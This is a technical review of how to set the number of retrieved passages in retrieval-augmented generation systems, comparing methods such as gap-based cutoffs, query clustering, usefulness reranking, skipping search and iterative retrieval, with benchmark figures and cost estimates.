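On factual questions, the reader received 934 tokens, or roughly nine passages at about 100 tokens each. Five of those were the added passages, so the cut usually came after the first few. An operator whose users ask only factual questions could fix k at nine and expect similar results.

The method depends heavily on the embedding model, the network that turns text into vectors. On HotpotQA, it found 71% of the relevant text with the BGE model but only 5.5% with GTE. On HoloBench, GTE did better. Spelling mistakes can shift the scores, and an attacker could write a passage that creates a false gap. The method also works poorly for a request like "Summarise this book", because similarity to those words does not indicate which passages matter.

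The HotpotQA lists had about 1,000 passages per question. In a collection of 21 million, the largest gap could fall thousands of places down the ranking, so an operator would have to look for it only among the top hundred or so passages. The paper does not test this restriction.

### Grouping questions before the search

A service that repeatedly receives the same kinds of question can learn in advance how many passages to retrieve for each kind. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (Xia, Yamangil and Wang, 2026) describes such a system for personal injury law. Answering "What is the plaintiff's date of birth?" usually requires one page of a case file, while "List all treatments with dates and providers" may require most of the medical record.

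They sorted 6,820 past questions into 80 groups by similarity of meaning and sampled 21 questions from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled every page of the case file, about 190 pages on average, as irrelevant, partly relevant or fully relevant. From these labels they computed NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that credits each relevant page, with less credit for lower ranks. A question's required depth, k*, is the last point at which one more page raises NDCG by at least 0.001. With μ as the average k* in a group and σ as its standard deviation, every new question in that group gets

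$$k=\mu+2\sigma,$$

up to a maximum of 100 pages. Questions with phrases such as "list all", about a fifth of the total, go straight to the maximum. Assigning a question to a group adds only a few milliseconds, because the search has to compute the question's vector anyway.

The formula can recommend more pages than a group needs. In a case of 190 pages, any relevant page in the top 100 raises NDCG by at least 0.0015, so k* is effectively the rank of the last relevant page. One partly relevant page at rank 90 can therefore make an easy question look hard. The paper's example of an easy question stops at 25 pages even though NDCG rises by another 0.1 afterwards, which suggests the system used a looser rule than the published one. Adding two standard deviations also increases the number of pages for groups whose questions vary widely in k*. If μ is 30, a group with a σ of 10 gets 50 pages,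 and one with a σ of 35 gets the maximum.

In a live test, the method raised F1 by 36.64% and token use by 51.19% compared with the service's usual fixed setting. The paper's reported savings apply only to simple questions. The extra tokens alone do not explain the gain in F1, since the method also beat a fixed 75 pages in an offline comparison. However, the paper does not define what F1 measures in these tests. If F1 scores the retrieved pages, a shorter list can raise it just by leaving out irrelevant ones.

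A language model also judged the answers separately, and those results are easier to interpret. Factual recall improved by 9% to 17% on complex questions, and answers to simple questions were equivalent with up to 23% fewer tokens.

This approach needs a large log of past questions and a way to label relevance. It works better for a company with a stable set of tasks than for open web search, where a new question may not belong to any known group. The operator also has to rebuild the groups when users' needs change.

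### Better ranking as a way to use fewer passages

An operator can improve the order of the passages so that a small k is enough, instead of changing k for each question. A standard reranker scores each passage's relevance to the question. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict whether a passage would help a particular reader model answer correctly.

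To make the training data, they gave the reader one passage at a time. Each passage received a usefulness score of

$$v=\frac{a+e}{2},$$

where a is 1 if the reader's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and e, from 0 to 1, measures how well the passage supports that answer. For "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?", a passage about the duet led Gemma2-9B to the correct answer, Linda Davis. Another passage, about a later album of duets, led it to Trisha Yearwood.

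The score handles hard negatives poorly. A passage that clearly supports a wrong answer, with e = 0.9, scores 0.45. One that merely reminds the reader of the right answer, with e = 0.1, scores 0.55, only slightly more. A second training objective, which depends only on whether the answer was correct, partly corrects for this.

With ten passages, Gemma2-9B answered 67% of questions correctly on average over five test sets, whether the passages were in the retriever's order or the new one. Both lists contained the same passages, which indicates that their order made little difference. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata kept only the top 5, 3 or 1, the new ranking gave higher accuracy than the retriever's because it more often kept the passages Gemma2-9B could use.

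In the cost example, if better ranking let 5 passages match the accuracy of 20, it would save $180 a day, minus the cost of running the ranking model on every candidate. The method needs a new ranking model for each reader and each task, and producing the training data takes several runs of the reader per question. The experiments did not cover questions that require combining several passages. For such questions, a passage with only the first fact may look useless by itself, and the ranking model could drop it.

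### When to skip the search

Passages can make answers worse when the model already knows the answer. In Taguchi and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93% on TriviaQA without passages, 87% with about 1,000 tokens of them and 93% with 5,000. On Natural Questions, it scored 47%, 44% and 59% at the same three settings. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the drops could be due to chance. Comparing k = 0 with only one small count can be misleading. On Natural Questions, it would have suggested switching off search, even though 5,000 tokens of passages raised the score by 12 points.

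The easiest way to decide whether to search is by the type of question. As shown earlier, retrieval helps most with rare, recent and private facts, so a system can always search for those and skip the search for familiar general knowledge. This rule takes almost no computation, but it fails when a familiar subject has recently changed.

Another option is to measure the model's confidence by generating several closed-book answers and searching only if they disagree. This can cost more than it saves. With Fable 5.2 and the token counts above, ten short answers cost about $0.036, while reading 20 passages costs $0.024. Confidence checks make sense mainly when search is slow or expensive, or when unhelpful passages often turn correct answers into wrong ones.

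Confidence is also least reliable on some of the questions where it matters most. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested several ways to predict which of Gemma2-9B's answers would be wrong. They report AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a test that includes questions about things that do not exist, comparing the meanings of ten answers scored 0.59, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.62, and predicting the usefulness of the best passage scored 0.81. The model had five passages in all these tests, so the figures for closed-book answers could differ.

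A model can also learn when to search. Taguchi and colleagues describe Self-RAG, an earlier system whose model generates special tokens to request passages. Self-RAG requires fine-tuning, so it can't be used with models that an operator can only access through a provider's service. General-purpose models can decide when to search if they are given a search tool, but Cao and colleagues found that they differ widely in how often they call it.

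### More passages or more searches

Some questions need a second search because the first query cannot find all the evidence. *RouteRAG* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks who created an NBC sitcom but identifies the show only by an actor, Johnny Pemberton, and his character, Bo Thompson. The paper's system first searches for the actor and the character and finds that the sitcom is *Superstore*. It then searches for the creator of *Superstore* and finds Justin Spitzer. A passage about the sitcom's creator may never mention Pemberton, so a single search might miss it even when retrieving 100 passages.

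This procedure is called iterative retrieval. Four searches with 5 passages each put up to 20 different passages in the prompt, but the model usually reads the earlier passages again after each search, so with n searches the number of passages it processes is

$$k+2k+\dots+nk=\frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Here that is 50 passages, which cost $0.060 at Fable 5.2's prices without caching, compared with $0.024 for one search with 20 passages. If the system adds each new set of passages at the end of the prompt, the cache can supply 30 of the 50, and the cost falls to about $0.025 plus any charge for writing to the cache. Caching doesn't remove the delay, because the searches still have to run one after another and the model has to write a new query each time.

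A fair comparison keeps the total constant, for example one search with 20 passages against four with 5. Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, made an early comparison of this kind with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They set a limit on the input tokens added up over all calls to the model. One version searched once, and the other split the question into simpler ones and could make up to five further searches. Both could also include worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the accepted answer:

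| Limit on total input tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one search | 50.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | 44.4 | 44.4 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| MuSiQue, one search | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| MuSiQue, several searches | 12.2 | 19.7 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, one search | 50.5 | 51.4 | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, several searches | 43.8 | 56.8 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

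With 16,000 tokens, one search did better than several on all three tests. With 128,000, several searches did much better on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA and about the same on HotpotQA. Retrieval alone does not explain the gain, since about 1,000 documents from one search already contained nearly all the evidence, yet accuracy with one search peaked between 100 and 500 documents. Splitting the question also gives the model a simpler task at each step.

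Each score comes from the best of many settings tried on the same questions, so they are all somewhat too high. The extra accuracy would also be expensive at current prices. Going from one search at 16,000 tokens to several at 128,000 would cost about $3.70 per extra correct answer on 2WikiMultiHopQA and $34 on HotpotQA. These figures assume that every question uses its full limit at $8 per million tokens, without caching.

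Smaller models may need training before further searches help them. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning to decide when to search and whether to use ordinary text retrieval, a graph of facts extracted from the passages, or both. These are average F1 scores on five test sets for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| One search | 32.0 |
| Repeated search with Search-o1, which relies on prompting | 22.1 |
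| RouteRAG's procedure without training | 36.2 |
| RouteRAG after training | 55.7 |

Allowing repeated searches added at most 4 points and lowered one system's score by 10. Training added almost 20 points, though some of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, as in the training studies described earlier.

RouteRAG received 3 passages per search and could take at most four steps. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 2.43 searches, or about 7 passages per question, counting repeats. Raising the number of passages per search improved accuracy, though by less beyond 3, and reduced the number of searches. The model evidently needed fewer searches when each one returned more evidence, so doubling the passages per search does not double the total it reads.

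The set-up may have affected the point where the gains shrink. The model was trained with 3 passages per search, so the tests with more passages differed from its training. Training also limited each set of search results to 500 tokens, about three 100-word passages. The paper does not state whether this limit was raised for the tests with more passages. If it was not, the model would have received little of the additional text.

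Rewarding the model for quick retrieval also reduced unnecessary searches. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2.25 searches instead of 2.70, and its average F1 was 60.6 instead of 59.5.

Questions about a whole collection need a different approach. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with over 2,000 CVs, in which systems have to count people, sort them or find the one with the most experience. For 42.6% of the questions, the evidence is spread over more than 20 documents, so one search with k = 20 cannot return all of it.

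GlobalRAG retrieves whole documents, uses a small language model to discard irrelevant ones, and passes counting and sorting to ordinary programs. IRCoT, an older method, alternates reasoning steps with searches and has no such filter. As the number of documents per search rose from 5 to 30, GlobalRAG kept improving, while IRCoT peaked at 10 and did worse with 30 than with 5.

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the filter. But in their main tests, IRCoT's average F1 was at most 1.52 out of 100, so its peak may mean little, and GlobalRAG's best average was only 6.63. In a related test, removing the filter lowered GlobalRAG's score from 7.27 to 6.74, and removing the counting and sorting programs as well lowered it to 1.51, so the programs contributed much more than the filter. Allowing up to five searches raised GlobalRAG's F1 from near zero to about 7, and further searches added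 less.

A system that can search several times also needs a rule for when to stop. Asking the model whether it has enough evidence works poorly for lists, because an incomplete list can look like a full answer. Taguchi and colleagues tested SELF-ROUTE, which gives the model 5,000 tokens of passages and provides the full text only if the model responds that it cannot answer. When 50,000 tokens of HoloBench's text were relevant, GPT-4o often answered too early. The system retrieved only 22% of the relevant text on average and scored 19.3, compared with 34.6 for a fixed budget of 50,000 tokens.

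When a question requires a chain of facts, the system can stop searching once it has evidence for every link. When the answer is a list, it is safer to continue until a search returns no new relevant items. Both cases need a maximum number of searches so that the system does not search indefinitely when the collection does not contain the answer.

### Starting points by type of task

The models in these iterative-search experiments are from 2024, and newer models may plan their searches better. The passage counts below assume about 100 words per passage and are starting points for an operator's own tests.

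| Task | Where to start | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known general facts | Compare k = 0, 5 and 20 | Skip the search only if k = 0 matches the best count |
| Rare, recent or private facts | One search, k = 10 to 20 | A reranker with k = 5 |
| Chains of two to four facts | 3 to 5 passages per search, up to four searches | One search with the same total number of passages |
| Lists drawn from many documents | k = 50 to 100, or a cut at the largest gap | More searches until no new items appear |
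| Counting, sorting and finding extremes | A database query, or whole documents with a program for the calculation | Whether the system finds every relevant document |
| Long written answers | k = 10 to 20, with several runs per question | Coverage of the necessary facts at larger k |
| Recurring questions in one field | A fixed k for all questions | A separate k for each group of questions |
| Follow-up questions on the same material | One search, with the passages kept in the cache | A new search when the subject changes |
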